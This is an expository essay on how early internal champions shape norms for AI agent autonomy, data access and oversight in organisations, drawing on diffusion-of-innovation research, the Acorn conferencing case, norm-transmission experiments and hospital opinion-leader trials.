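# How early internal champions shape the norms for deploying AI agents in organisations

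## What an internal champion is, and what must be decided when an AI agent is deployed

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in steps using tools, for example to run commands, edit files, search a mailbox or send messages. An organisation that deploys one must decide how much the agent may do without asking anyone, which files and accounts it may access, and who checks what it did. When a few keen employees start using an agent before any policy exists, their habits are the only existing practice, and colleagues who start later may copy them.

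Researchers have studied such people, whom they call champions, since the 1960s. They know a good deal about how champions get a new technology funded and used, but few have asked whether champions also set the rules for its use, and whether those rules survive once the champions have left.

### Champions, opinion leaders and early adopters

The idea of a champion goes back to Donald Schön's *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), a Harvard Business Review article on why inventors struggled to sell truly new products to the American armed forces. Schön concluded that "the new idea either finds a champion or dies". His champion (he wrote only of men) stakes himself on an idea that may well fail, uses informal salesmanship and pressure to get it through, and does far more than his job requires. Some champions lose their careers when the idea fails.

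Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues (2018) reviewed 85 articles in *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations* and found that later writers never agreed on a definition. Some exclude managers, while others expect to find champions near the top. In the Fortune 1000 firms that *Raising Radicals* covers, champions came from both the top and lower levels, and preliminary results suggested that top managers step in when a venture is expensive and visible.

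Research on information systems often uses Roure's 1999 definition, which *Champions of IS Innovations* (Renken and Heeks, 2019) quotes in full. Roure defines a champion as someone who made "a decisive contribution to the innovation" by promoting it enthusiastically to win resources or the support of top management. This definition is a problem for research because if people count as champions only when their contribution has proved decisive, no study could find that champions make no difference. It is safer to define a champion without reference to the result, as a member of an organisation who promotes a new technology there beyond what the job requires. An appointed champion, nearly the reverse of what Schön described, is an employee whom the organisation formally names to promote a technology among colleagues.

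Promoting a technology, using it early and being the person others listen to are three different things. *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, is the standard work on how new ideas spread. It defines diffusion as the process in which people communicate an innovation to one another through certain channels, over time, within a social system. The running total of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Rogers sorts people by when they adopt, from innovators and early adopters to laggards. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation*, a short teaching summary, gives innovators as 2.5% of a population and early adopters as the next 13.5%. Inside a company, it is more useful to take "early adopter" in its looser everyday sense of someone who uses a technology before most colleagues do, whether or not they promote it.

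An opinion leader is someone whose colleagues seek their advice and tend to follow their practice, whether or not that person favours the new technology. The JoVE summary equates early adopters with opinion leaders, but Rogers's own account does not match the two so neatly. Opinion leaders earn their following by being technically competent and approachable and by conforming to the group's norms, so in a group that dislikes change they tend to dislike it too. Others often see the most innovative member as a deviant with little credibility.

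Rogers illustrates the gap with Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, where a health worker named Nelida spent two years urging households to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. Local custom linked boiled water with illness, and Nelida had spent much of her effort on women such as one the village considered sickly and another it shunned as an outsider from the highlands. Other households did not follow either woman's example, and Nelida had ignored the opinion leaders they might have followed. Similarly, the first person in an office to give an agent access to their mailbox may be someone whose judgement colleagues would not rely on.

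Research covers what innovation champions do better than how they change their organisations. *Innovation Champions' Activities and Influences in Organisations* (Drechsler, Reibenspiess and colleagues, 2021) searched 149 journals and conference proceedings and kept 92 relevant articles. These describe how champions push an idea, obtain resources, win backing, build coalitions and clear obstacles. *Promoting Digital Innovation and Transformation* (Drechsler, 2023), a dissertation that includes the review, counts only six studies of how champions change an organisation. Those six report effects on culture, knowledge management, personnel practices and strategy. These effects are the closest the 92 articles come to rules about what a tool may do, but they are not very close. Drechsler adds that the causal effect of champions on organisational outcomes is hard to determine.

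The literature also describes champions favourably. Of the 85 articles Reibenspiess and colleagues reviewed, 20 describe champions as creative, 20 as enthusiastic, 16 as self-confident and 13 as risk-taking. They found a lack of research on negative traits such as narcissism, and even then they wanted researchers to study whether such traits might help projects succeed.

The conditions in which champions and similar innovators do well are more awkward for anyone interested in oversight. Six of the articles treat centralised decision-making as a barrier to these innovators, four link formal rules and procedures to less entrepreneurship, and one suggests that weak internal control can help, because it lets champions divert money and staff to their projects. Researchers who judge champions by whether the innovation succeeds will count weak control as an advantage, but someone choosing who should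 write the rules for an AI agent might well see it as a warning.

### What happens between the request and the result

Suppose a person asks an agent to find October's unpaid invoices and send reminders. A program passes that text to a language model, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which is either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to search the accounts folder. Only the program can open the folder. It first checks the request against its settings, which determine whether it runs the action, refuses it or stops for a person's approval. The program then adds the result to the model's input, and the model responds again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, the program reaches a limit, or someone stops it.

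People can intervene before the loop starts by choosing the agent's tools, accounts and settings and writing its instructions. During the loop they can stop the agent or answer a permission prompt, in which the agent asks for approval before taking an action. The prompt for a reminder email might show the address and the draft, and let the person allow it, refuse it, or allow every action of that kind from then on. The last option can turn a hurried answer into a standing rule. Afterwards people can read the result and undo changes they dislike, such as edits to a file, but they cannot undo an email that a customer has already read.

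A rule such as "ask before writing to customers" can be given to the model as a written instruction or enforced by a setting in the surrounding program. The model will usually follow the instruction but may not, while the setting blocks the email whatever text the model produces.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people on self-contained work, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour task is therefore one that a capable newcomer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need less time. As agents take on longer tasks, a person who insists on approving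 every action has to answer more prompts, while a person who approves nothing sees only the end result.

### Autonomy, data access and oversight

A deployment norm is a shared expectation or formal rule about one of these three matters. The word "norm" covers habits as well as policies. Rogers describes norms as established behaviour patterns that define what a group will tolerate, and an office can have those without any written policy.

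Autonomy is how much an agent may do without asking a person first. An agent that arranges meetings, for example, might propose times and wait for approval, invite colleagues freely but get approval before writing to a client, or manage the whole diary alone.

Data access concerns which files, databases and accounts an agent or its users may reach. For example, a personnel officer may want a summary of holiday requests stored on a shared drive that also holds salaries and disciplinary letters. Connecting the whole drive takes a minute. Limiting the agent to one folder means somebody has to create the folder, move the requests and keep it up to date, so it is tempting to give the agent the whole drive.

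Oversight is the question of who checks an agent's actions or results, when, and with what power to stop them. If an agent matches invoices to orders and prepares payments, a bookkeeper could approve each payment before it is sent, check twenty of them at the end of the month, or receive a report she cannot act on. A company could truthfully call any of these human oversight.

A strict choice on one matter can make up for a loose choice on another. An agent that works unprompted on copies of old files can do less damage than one that stops for approval at every step while logged in as the finance director. Counting users also provides very little information about norms, because two departments where everyone uses the same agent every day may differ on autonomy, data access and oversight. Studies that measure adoption therefore don't show whether norms have spread.

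### How an early user could set a norm

There are at least four ways for somebody who starts early to shape what later colleagues do:

- Showing colleagues a way of working. A champion demonstrates the agent at a team meeting with the permission prompts switched off, because the demonstration runs more smoothly, and the audience takes that for the normal way to use it.
- Choosing the settings that others inherit. A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another, and whoever sets up a shared project often picks its defaults. An administrator can go further with managed settings, which are fixed for every user in the organisation.
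- Writing the guidance. This might be a page on the company wiki, or an instruction file: a text file stored with a project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of each session.
- Granting exceptions. A colleague wants to connect the customer database for one week only, the champion agrees, and the next person to ask points to the precedent.

Of the ways a champion can shape norms, only demonstration depends on their standing with colleagues. Someone nobody would imitate can still write the instruction file that forty people use without opening it. Norms of deployment may spread quite differently from use of the agents themselves, because a setting reaches people who have never met its author, and early rules can outlast the reasons for them. A default may also have no author within the organisation. Coding agents come with the vendor's permission defaults,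 which a team may never change.

Formal authority has limits too. Rogers distinguishes choices that individuals make for themselves, choices that a group makes by consensus, and choices that a few people with power make for everyone. Innovations generally spread fastest through the last kind, though people may circumvent it. In his example, a 1966 American law put seat belts in every new car, but drivers still decided whether to fasten them. Similarly, a company that makes a permission prompt compulsory cannot make anyone read it before clicking.

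### Why likeness between colleagues does not prove influence

If nine in ten people in a sales team with a vocal champion let the agent email customers unprompted, and two in ten do in a finance team with no champion, the champion may not be the cause of the difference. People who choose sales may worry less about a clumsy email than people who choose accountancy. The sales manager may have told everyone to work faster. The champion may have joined that team because it was already relaxed about such things. These are forms of selection, in which people behave alike because similar people work together or share circumstances, rather than because one influenced another. A map of who talks to whom won't show whether the champion influenced the team, since people mostly talk to others like themselves, which Rogers calls homophily.

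Rogers and his colleague Lawrence Kincaid compared 24 villages in South Korea where a national programme had promoted the same range of contraceptives for ten years. In one village, 51% had adopted the intrauterine device and a single couple had chosen vasectomy. In another, vasectomy had reached 23%, and in a third every adopter used the pill. Rogers attributes the differences mainly to village norms. Because the programme was uniform, the comparison rules out the possibility that officials promoted different methods in different places, but not other explanations, such as a nearby clinic that was good at one procedure.

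Rogers also describes two women from the study who match on age, literacy, number of children, husband's schooling and farm size. One lives in a village where 57% of eligible couples use family planning, the other in a village where 26% do. He predicts that the first woman is more likely to adopt it. Matching can only account for traits the researcher measured, and Rogers concedes that separating the effect of a group's structure from the characteristics of its members is complicated.

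The clearest evidence would come from a randomised trial, in which an organisation picks at random which teams get a champion and compares how the teams configure their agents some months later. Random assignment spreads cautious and careless people across both groups, so a lasting difference larger than chance would produce points to the champions. The comparison has to cover permission settings, data connections and checks on results. A trial that records only how often people use the agent could show that champions raise use, but not whether anyone copied their attitude to risk.

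If champions were not assigned to teams by lottery, timing can help show whether they caused a change. If a team began switching off permission prompts before the champion arrived, the champion did not start the practice. If it began afterwards, researchers still need to compare the team with a similar one that had no champion, because both may have received a new version of the agent that month, which could explain the change. A practice that stops when the champion leaves probably depended on that person, while one that continues may have become a norm or may have suited the work all along.

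Agent deployments leave a kind of evidence that Rogers's villages lacked. Settings and instruction files often record who changed which line and when, so an investigator can sometimes trace a rule to the person who wrote it. But the author mattered only if someone else in the same position would have written a different rule. The best way to judge that is to compare similar teams with different founders. If they all ended up with the same rule, it probably came from the work or the vendor.

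## The first rules of a Japanese laboratory's conferencing system, and how long first rules last

In 1989 four young software engineers at a large Japanese manufacturer set up a message system for their project. Within a few months everyone on the project had to use it, under rules that the engineers and a few colleagues had written. Researchers later read the emails in which this group discussed the rules, and the emails show in some detail how a few enthusiasts came to decide how everyone else should use the system.

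The case is relevant to who may read what, who checks a message before it goes out, and whether early rules last. It has no bearing on how much an agent may do unasked, because the system did not involve AI and took no actions of its own.

### How four engineers came to run the system

The project, which the researchers call Acorn, was meant to produce a new computer. It ran for 17 months, from September 1989 to February 1991, and brought together about 150 people from three laboratories in the firm's research and development division. Four of its six teams wrote software, one built hardware and one handled administration. Everyone was used to computers and many already had email, but most had never used a computer conferencing system, a set of shared message boards that people can read and post to at any time. Acorn's system ran on a modified version of the software behind Usenet, a network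 of public discussion groups older than the web. Each board was called a newsgroup.

Orlikowski, Yates and colleagues (1994) described the case in a working paper, and their article *Shaping Electronic Communication* followed in 1995. Much of the detail comes from a companion paper by the same four researchers, Okamura, Fujimoto and colleagues (1994), *Helping CSCW Applications Succeed*. (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how groups use software together.)

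The four engineers had used a similar Japanese network at university. They brought email into their own laboratory about two years before Acorn, and a year later they added a news-system with three newsgroups. They championed both. Email spread, but at that point hardly anyone except the four and a few friends used the news-system.

The Acorn project gave the engineers an opportunity, because a project of that size needed someone to keep its workstations connected. They explained this to the managers and volunteered, and the managers let them do it as part of their regular work. Five more people joined so that every team had a representative, and the nine became the Network Administration Group for Acorn, or NAGA. They met about twice a month and decided by consensus.

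In its November 1989 announcement, NAGA said its goal was to raise the project's productivity by improving communication, which went well beyond cables and workstations. The managers had approved a technical support group, and the group then used that position to reorganise how 150 people communicated with each other.

The researchers call this kind of work technology-use mediation. They define mediators as people who intervene deliberately, with the organisation's authorisation, in how others use a technology. Mediators adapt the technology to its setting, change the setting where that helps, and continue doing both after everyone has started using the technology, whereas champions matter mostly until adoption. NAGA's founders were champions first and mediators afterwards. Once the managers had approved the group, its members were close to being appointed champions, although the idea of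 appointing them had come from the founders.

### From a question on a message board to a daily obligation

In December 1989 NAGA posted a question to the whole project about whether the news-system should carry official business. Most people who replied were in favour, but only people who already used the system would have seen the question. NAGA's members knew this, so they talked to non-users individually. They also consulted the project managers, whose consent they needed.

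On 26 December they went through the firm's existing channels one by one and decided what each should be for:

- The daily lunchtime meeting, which company policy required, would only confirm what the news-system had already announced.
- Routing slips, which people used to pass documents round a group, would stop.
- Bulletin boards would carry printed material only, with at least a summary on the news-system.
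- Email would be for confidential or urgent information, and "urgent" meant that colleagues needed it within a day.

NAGA then persuaded the six team leaders and the project manager to make the system compulsory. On 30 January 1990 the project manager announced that everyone had to read two newsgroups, general and announce, every day. NAGA posted its guidelines the same day.

The group also changed the software. It made Japanese characters work in subject lines, added a practice newsgroup, and let reluctant users, mostly managers, read and post by email. It gave each team a local newsgroup to replace the team's email list, because beginners might find it easier to write to twenty colleagues than to the whole project. Almost half of all messages in the first weeks went to these local groups.

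Any member of the project could read and post in any team's local newsgroup. NAGA left the groups open on purpose and told people that other teams were welcome, because it wanted information to move between teams. People from outside a group's own team wrote about a third of the messages. This openness is the nearest thing in the case to a norm about data access. A few enthusiasts chose it, and the project worked that way from then on. NAGA also advised people to leave sensitive information out of their posts, so protecting it was up to each author. Connecting an AI agent to a whole shared drive and asking colleagues to be careful what they save there is much the same choice.

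Traffic rose from about 20 messages a week before the announcement to about 200 after it, and stayed near that level, holidays aside, until the firm announced the end of the project in early 1991.

This is evidence about use, and it's hard to say how much of the rise came from NAGA's own persuasion. The managers' order, the local newsgroups and the software improvements all arrived at about the same time, and there was no similar project without a NAGA to compare with. The same engineers had promoted much the same tool in their old laboratory without an order from above and had almost no success, which suggests that the order mattered. Okamura and colleagues describe the managers' support as very influential. The figures also count posts, whereas the order was about reading, so a person could have ignored both compulsory newsgroups for a year without affecting the count.

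### Which of the rules people followed

NAGA's members exchanged 438 emails during the project, 223 of them about running the news-system. The researchers sorted these 223 into 97 topics, many of which were about rules that had not worked as intended.

One such rule concerned rec, a newsgroup for hobbies and other recreation. The project managers asked NAGA to ban its use during office hours, and NAGA did. People kept using it at work, and NAGA never fully stopped them. NAGA's members could see the violations, because they read the newsgroups too, but they relied on education and reminders.

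The compulsory newsgroups had a different problem. NAGA wanted them kept for important announcements, but three weeks after the launch somebody asked pointedly in the "general" newsgroup whether smoking was not prohibited in a certain room. Others posted there because they did not know where else to post. Rewriting the definitions of the two newsgroups several times did not help. NAGA solved the problem in October 1990 by replacing both with new official newsgroups, where a moderator read every submission and posted only those that mattered to the whole group.

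Nearly nine months of explaining the rule had failed, but a moderator with the power to hold back messages succeeded. The difference between written instructions and enforced settings is much the same for an AI agent, though here people were ignoring the instruction. The moderator also provided oversight.

People did follow some rules that took effort. Usenet-style software can copy the whole of an earlier message into a reply, and NAGA asked people to cut the copy down to the relevant part. In a sample of messages from across the newsgroups, people had edited 93% of the copied passages. NAGA's members did this in their own messages from the start, and some users had probably learned to do it elsewhere, so the reminder can't explain all of the editing. In October 1990, NAGA was still complaining that many quotations were too long.

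Some of the rules began with something ordinary users already wanted or were doing, which the early enthusiasts in NAGA then made official. A person who ordered books and magazines asked where to announce new arrivals, so NAGA created a newsgroup called headlines, which that person then used a few times a month. When NAGA noticed users posting about lost belongings in various places, it created a newsgroup for lost property. A list of newsgroups and their creators would therefore overstate NAGA's role.

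### Habits that nobody discussed

In a follow-up study of how people wrote once they were on the system, *Explicit and Implicit Structuring of Genres*, Yates, Orlikowski and Okamura (1995) coded 2,028 of the project's 9,302 messages by purpose and form. They were looking for genres, which are recognisable types of communication such as the memo, the trip report or the announcement. The published version, *Explicit and Implicit Structuring of Genres in Electronic Communication* (1999), describes two ways genres took hold. NAGA deliberately shaped those shared by the whole project, by copying existing forms, changing them, or making use of requests as they arose. Within the teams, people carried over forms they already knew and varied them without discussing it.

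The researchers looked closely at two teams, a software team called SG4 and the hardware team, SYS. Announcements made up about 30% of messages in both, and memos about a quarter. The differences were in the rest:

| Share of the team's own messages | SG4 (software) | SYS (hardware) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies quoting an earlier message | 28% | 13% |
| Requests for information or volunteers | 6% | 15% |
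| Formal reports | under 5% | 11% |

The teams also moved in different directions over time. In SG4 the quoted replies, which often read like conversation, rose from 27% of messages in the first three months to 39% in the last three. In SYS they fell, while formal reports and memos in the old paper style became more common. The teams worked under the same NAGA rules, and each had at least one NAGA member. Interviewees said that nobody in the teams had talked about how to use the system.

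Yates and colleagues suggest several reasons. SG4 had more experience with email, SYS worked to firmer deadlines, and members came from different laboratories. The mix of laboratories nearly misled the researchers. SG4 members from Lab B wrote far more conversational messages than anyone else, 54% of them quoted replies, which made Lab B's culture look chatty. Interviews indicated that Lab B was the most formal of the three. Only three of its ten members in SG4 posted regularly, and they were unusual people who mostly replied to discussions others had started. Most of the rest stayed away from the local newsgroup and seem to have kept to paper and conversation. This kind of selection makes early users poor guides to their colleagues, and the researchers would have missed it if they had only counted messages.

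The follow-up suggests that a central group can set a few rules for deploying agents while teams develop their own habits in whatever the rules leave open. A company might have one policy on which databases an agent may reach and a dozen practices for how carefully people read its work. This is only an analogy, because the habits in the study concerned the form of messages, and a conversational reply carries none of the risk of a payment run that nobody has checked.

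Yates and colleagues also compare Acorn with an earlier case, in which programmers at several American universities and firms designed a programming language, Common LISP, over an email list. Most of that group's habits formed without discussion. But the person coordinating the manual needed decisions, and the list had no way to make them, so he announced an email ballot, explained how to reply and posted the results. The group used the procedure another five times. He had no group like NAGA to back him, and his procedure seems to have caught on because it solved a problem everybody could see.

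The researchers describe the Acorn work as exploratory and warn about applying its findings to other countries, firms and less technical people. Their main informant about NAGA was one of its members, and the claim that communication improved rests on what participants told them. An earlier version of the work, *Technology Mediation* (Okamura, Orlikowski and colleagues, 1993), calls mediation "under-appreciated, under-utilized, and under-managed", and all the papers are fairly enthusiastic about it. The researchers studied whether NAGA helped people use the system, but not whether its rules were good.

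A bigger gap is that nobody can know whether the rules would have lasted without the people who wrote them. The firm cancelled Acorn for unrelated reasons while NAGA was still in charge, and use of the system collapsed.

### How soon practice sets

Tyre and Orlikowski came closer to that question in *Windows of Opportunity* (1994), a study of three manufacturing and service organisations. They found that users explored and modified a new technology during a short period after its introduction, whereas most researchers at the time assumed that people improve a technology gradually as they gain experience. After that period, growing routine limited further changes, and the technology and the way people used it tended to "congeal". Problems still unsolved by then often became part of normal practice.

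Their article for managers, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* (1993), gives a rough length for this period. Effort and attention declined dramatically "after the first few months of use". Users returned to their regular production work and came to take the technology and their habits around it for granted.

People reconsidered their practice after a discrepant event, meaning something that did not fit the routine, or after users discovered something themselves. With an AI agent, the first might be an email sent to the wrong customer, and the second might be a colleague noticing that the agent can work on a copy of the accounts instead of the originals. Between such events, practice could stay the same for a long time. The research suggests that if nobody is named to check the agent's work during the first busy weeks, people may get used to nobody checking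 it.

Tyre and Orlikowski found that leading Japanese firms also changed in bursts, but that their managers actively exploited these episodes, while the European and American firms in the study mostly just went through them. NAGA similarly saved up complaints that small fixes had not resolved and dealt with them together in two reorganisations, in April and October 1990. The April changes added archives for reference material, because the software deleted every message after three months. The October changes introduced the moderators.

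Acorn's rules were still changing nine months after the launch, which may seem odd if practice sets within months. This was probably because nine people had time and permission to keep revising them. A champion who sets up an agent for a department and then gets promoted leaves nobody with that time and permission. So whether early rules last may depend less on who wrote them than on whether anyone still has the job of revising them.

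Acorn's team was also newly formed. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), a paper on research teams, hypothesises that established teams resist reorganising their work more than newly formed ones do, because they would have to renegotiate responsibilities and change workflows that already work. If that is right, NAGA had an easy start, and a champion who brings an agent into a ten-year-old accounts department will have to deal with existing rules.

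### Replacing the members one by one

Psychologists have tested more directly how long rules persist, by planting a rule in a small group and then replacing members until nobody who knew its origin is left. Caldwell and Millen (2008) used this method to study how groups pass on improvements, and describe the group as a miniature society in which replacing participants stands in for the succession of generations. A "generation" is usually a single replacement, so completely renewing a small group can take three or four generations.

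Jacobs and Campbell published the classic version in 1961. It relies on an illusion in which a still point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. People asked how far it moved give sincere answers that vary a good deal. Those judging alone said about four inches on average. Jacobs and Campbell put newcomers into groups with confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenters and called out answers of about 15 or 16 inches. The newcomers then gave much larger estimates than they would have given alone. After each round of judgements, one member left and a new one joined. The confederates left first, followed by the genuine participants who had been there longest.

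The exaggerated answers survived for about four or five generations after the last confederate had gone. By then, people were passing on a figure they had learned only from others who had learned it the same way. But each generation's estimates were a little lower, and without anyone having to argue against the rule, the groups eventually gave the answers that people give on their own.

As an invented example, suppose each newcomer closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the group's habit and what people would do if left alone. After *n* replacements, 0.8ⁿ of the original gap remains, which is 41% after four replacements and 11% after ten. If each newcomer closes half of the remaining gap, only 6% is left after four. If the planted rule is what people would have done anyway, there is no gap and the habit doesn't change.

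Weick and Gilfillan (1971) showed that the effort a rule demands can matter a great deal to how long it lasts. Three players heard a target number, and each chose a number without talking to the others, aiming for the three to add up to the target. The experimenters taught the founding members of some groups an easy strategy and those of other groups a hard one that worked equally well. As new players replaced old ones, groups abandoned the hard strategy by about the fourth generation but were still using the easy one after eleven.

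This experiment most resembles an office, because the players had a job to do and the rule was a way of doing it. The hard strategy's results were no worse, but it took more work and had no benefit that a newcomer could see.

MacNeil and Sherif (1976) used the moving light again and varied how arbitrary the planted rule was, meaning how far it lay from the range people would settle on without influence. People conformed less to the more arbitrary rule, and it decayed faster over the generations.

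A related result comes from experiments with no group present. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a page in the documentation of a software platform for online experiments, describes work by Kalish and colleagues (2007). One person learned how two quantities were related and took a test, their answers became the next person's training material, and so on down a chain. Over time, the answers came to reflect what learners had been inclined to believe before the training, largely regardless of what the chain had started with.

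Payoffs can also hold a tradition in place. In one later experiment, groups of four chose together between anagrams printed on red cards and on blue cards, and every 12 minutes a new person replaced the longest-serving member. Which colour earned more depended on the length of a delay that the experimenters set. The groups developed traditions that favoured the better-paid colour, and these were stronger where the difference in earnings was larger. Members taught newcomers by explaining the payoffs correctly, by giving false reasons, or by pressing them to comply. A newcomer to an office may likewise hear that "legal requires" an approval step that the legal department doesn't know about.

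### A prediction about burdensome and convenient rules

Together, these experiments suggest that a group's early rule lasts if newcomers find it easy and close to what they would have done anyway, and fades if it takes effort and they see no benefit.

Applied to AI agents, this means that early rules that save people work should outlast those that add to it. Suppose an early champion asks everyone to read each change an agent proposes before accepting it. That takes effort every time, and on most days the change is fine, so each new colleague has a reason to skim and eventually to stop. If the champion instead allows the agent to edit files without asking, newcomers save time from their first day and have no reason to question the permission. If this holds, loose early choices about autonomy and data access would tend to last, while strict ones would need somebody to maintain them.

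The same reasoning, however, weakens the case for the champion's influence. If a permission lasts because newcomers would have chosen it themselves, the champion did not cause it to last and perhaps did not cause it at all. A champion's influence should be clearest where newcomers have no strong preference, such as which folder the agent's reports go into. Most of these choices may last for years and matter very little, but some, such as which account the agent logs in with, only seem trivial to the people making them.

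The Acorn case partly fits the prediction. The ban on recreational reading at work took away something users enjoyed, and it was failing even while the people who wrote it were still there. Opening every team's newsgroup to everybody was convenient, and it lasted for the whole project. But most people also trimmed their quotations, though it was a small chore. They kept doing it in the local groups too, where about nine in ten quoted passages had been edited. Perhaps the chore was small enough to tolerate, or perhaps it helped that other people's untrimmed messages annoyed everyone. An early check on an agent's work might last for the same reason if skipping it visibly causes trouble for colleagues.

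There are also good reasons not to rely too much on the laboratory results. Participants had no job to lose, no auditor and no customer, and they could drop a rule whenever they liked. Organisations keep many burdensome rules for decades, such as requiring two signatures on large payments, because someone enforces them and people remember, or have heard about, the fraud that led to them. Software can also remove the choice to drop a rule. If an administrator locks a permission prompt on in managed settings, the hundredth new employee will still see it, though people may lose the habit of reading it.

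Poor feedback could work against the prediction. In another experiment, people built towers in sequences, each learning from earlier builders. When they could not easily tell whether a new design would score well, designs stayed closer to the tradition of their own sequence, which suggests that people were copying more. Someone using an AI agent often can't tell whether a check is worthwhile, since serious mistakes are rare and may come to light months later. On this evidence, uncertainty might lead newcomers to copy a strict rule they don't understand, at least while their colleagues still visibly follow it, but it might equally lead them to copy a loose one.

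AI agents also change much faster than staff turn over. In a team of five that replaces one person a year, the four or five generations of the light experiment would take four or five years. Long before then, a new version of an agent may bring new permission modes or make the old check pointless. Either would count as a discrepant event in Tyre and Orlikowski's sense and lead the team to reconsider its practice. The people who set the first rules will often still be there when this happens, which the replacement experiments were designed to rule out. A check may therefore erode mostly because the same people get tired of it, which these experiments did not measure. Records of how people answer permission prompts as they gain experience with a coding agent are a more direct test.

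## Hospital trials of opinion leaders

Since about 1980, medical researchers have run randomised trials in which some hospitals or practices get help from a respected colleague and others do not. Because random assignment reduces selection bias, these trials are probably the best guide to how far one influential person can change what colleagues do. Nearly all of them measure whether doctors and nurses take up a recommended treatment, so they provide evidence about use rather than oversight. A non-randomised study of a new heart operation comes closer to oversight, because it examined whether nurses felt able to interrupt a surgeon.

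### Finding the person colleagues listen to

Most trials find their opinion leaders by sending a questionnaire to the members of a professional group, such as all the obstetricians at a hospital, asking which colleagues are knowledgeable, humane and good at teaching others. The researchers then recruit the people with the most nominations. A quicker method is to ask a few well-placed people, such as the heads of nursing, for names.

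*Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviews 24 of these trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In the trials that reported response rates to the questionnaire, 30% to 67% of the people asked replied. A leader chosen by a third of the doctors may have no influence over the rest.

Grimshaw, Eccles and colleagues (2006), in *Is the involvement of opinion leaders in the implementation of research findings*, tested two ways of identifying opinion leaders among doctors, nurses and practice managers in Scotland. One asked people to name influential colleagues and the other asked them to rate their own influence. The two methods picked out different people, and the leaders also seemed to differ from one medical problem to another. Similarly, the person everybody in an office consults about contracts may have no particular influence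 over how they use an AI agent.

Once recruited, opinion leaders teach by talking to colleagues one at a time, running small tutorials, speaking at hospital meetings or putting their names to written advice. In one Canadian trial, nurses in ten maternity hospitals tried to get colleagues to spend more time supporting women in labour, partly to reduce the use of epidurals. They acted out scenes, surveyed patients and checked records. At one hospital they moved the comfortable chairs from the nursing station to the labour rooms. Most of the leaders thought informal chats in small groups worked best and that formal presentations and leaflets worked worst. The trial found no effect on epidural use, perhaps because many women wanted an epidural whatever the nurses did.

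*Changing hearts and minds*, a paper on social influence in health care, notes that opinion leaders by definition influence people informally, yet many trials gave them formal jobs such as running classes. For 16 of the 24 trials, Flodgren and colleagues could not find out how often the leaders dealt with their co-workers.

In the lightest programmes, leaders were asked only to sign a page of evidence, which researchers then faxed to doctors. Two of the three trials of this approach found no clear effect. The third found one, but it also included phone calls to patients and reminders to doctors, so the signature may not have caused it. A champion who signs a company-wide email about using agents carefully is doing roughly the same thing, and I would not expect it to have much effect.

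### How much difference a leader makes

The trials mostly measure compliance, meaning the share of eligible patients who got the recommended care. To allow for different starting points, Flodgren and colleagues subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the leaders' group. In a heart attack trial by Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998), the share of eligible patients who received aspirin rose from 77% to 90% in hospitals with leaders and fell from 80% to 77% in the others. The effect is (90 − 77) − (77 − 80) = 16 percentage points.

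Eighteen trials had the figures needed for this calculation. Flodgren and colleagues took the median result within each trial and then the median across trials, which was 10.8 percentage points. The gain was below 3.5 points in a quarter of the trials and above 14.6 in another quarter. If 50 of every 100 patients would have received the right care anyway, a typical programme raises that to about 61.

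*Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* reports that results in the previous version of the review ranged from a 15-point fall to a 72-point rise.

The leaders account for only part of the 10.8-point gain, because many programmes combined a leader with reminders, workshops or performance reports and compared the whole package with nothing. Five trials gave both groups the same extra help and added a leader to only one group. Their median gain was 7.1 points, with the middle half of results ranging from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 19. Flodgren and colleagues think this may be nearer the true effect of the leaders. Seven patients in 100 is a more sensible figure to use for other settings than eleven.

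That still compares well with the alternatives. In separate Cochrane reviews, the median gain was 5.6 points for visits by outside educators, 4.3 for showing staff how their performance compares, and about 2 for printed material. The reviews cover different trials, so the ranking is rough.

Flodgren and colleagues rate the evidence as moderately certain, which in their scheme means that new research could well change the estimate. Thirteen of the 24 trials had design weaknesses that could have biased their results, although the stronger trials gave much the same median. It remains uncertain whether patients were healthier as a result, and no trial reported what the leaders cost.

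### Births after a caesarean section

Jonathan Lomas and colleagues (1991) ran one of the best-known trials, on births after a caesarean section. Obstetricians used to perform a repeat caesarean on most women who had previously had one. Guidelines already recommended that more of these women attempt a vaginal birth, which doctors call a trial of labour.

Publishing the guidelines had not been enough to change what most obstetricians did. Researchers surveyed obstetricians in Ontario before and after the release of national advice to perform fewer caesareans. At least 87% knew of the advice and more than 80% agreed with it, but only a third said they had changed their practice because of it. *Retailing Research*, an article on evidence in childbirth services, describes this as the usual pattern. Guidelines inform and persuade doctors, but hardly any evaluations had found a significant change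 in what they did.

Lomas and colleagues randomly allocated 16 counties to three groups and took one community hospital from each county. The study included 76 doctors. Eight hospitals received only printed material. In four, the doctors also got audit and feedback, in which someone reviews their records and tells them how their practice measures up. In each of the other four, a doctor chosen by colleagues in a questionnaire taught the others about the guideline at least three times over 12 months. The researchers then examined 3,552 patient records covering 24 months.

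| Women with a previous caesarean | Printed material | Audit and feedback | Opinion leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted a vaginal birth | 28.3% | 21.4% | 38.2% |
| Gave birth vaginally | 14.5% | 11.8% | 25.3% |

Hospitals with opinion leaders had about 10 more attempts at vaginal birth and 11 more vaginal births per 100 women than hospitals that received only printed material. Lomas and colleagues also reported the increase in vaginal births as 85%, a relative figure that sounds much larger because so few women had given birth this way to begin with. Audit and feedback made no difference. Women in the leaders' group spent less time in hospital, and the researchers found no medical harm from any of the programmes.

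The result comes from only four leaders in four hospitals, so one unusually persuasive doctor could account for a good part of the gain. The researchers also analysed the births as if they were independent, although women at the same hospital share the same few doctors. Flodgren and colleagues point out this error, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

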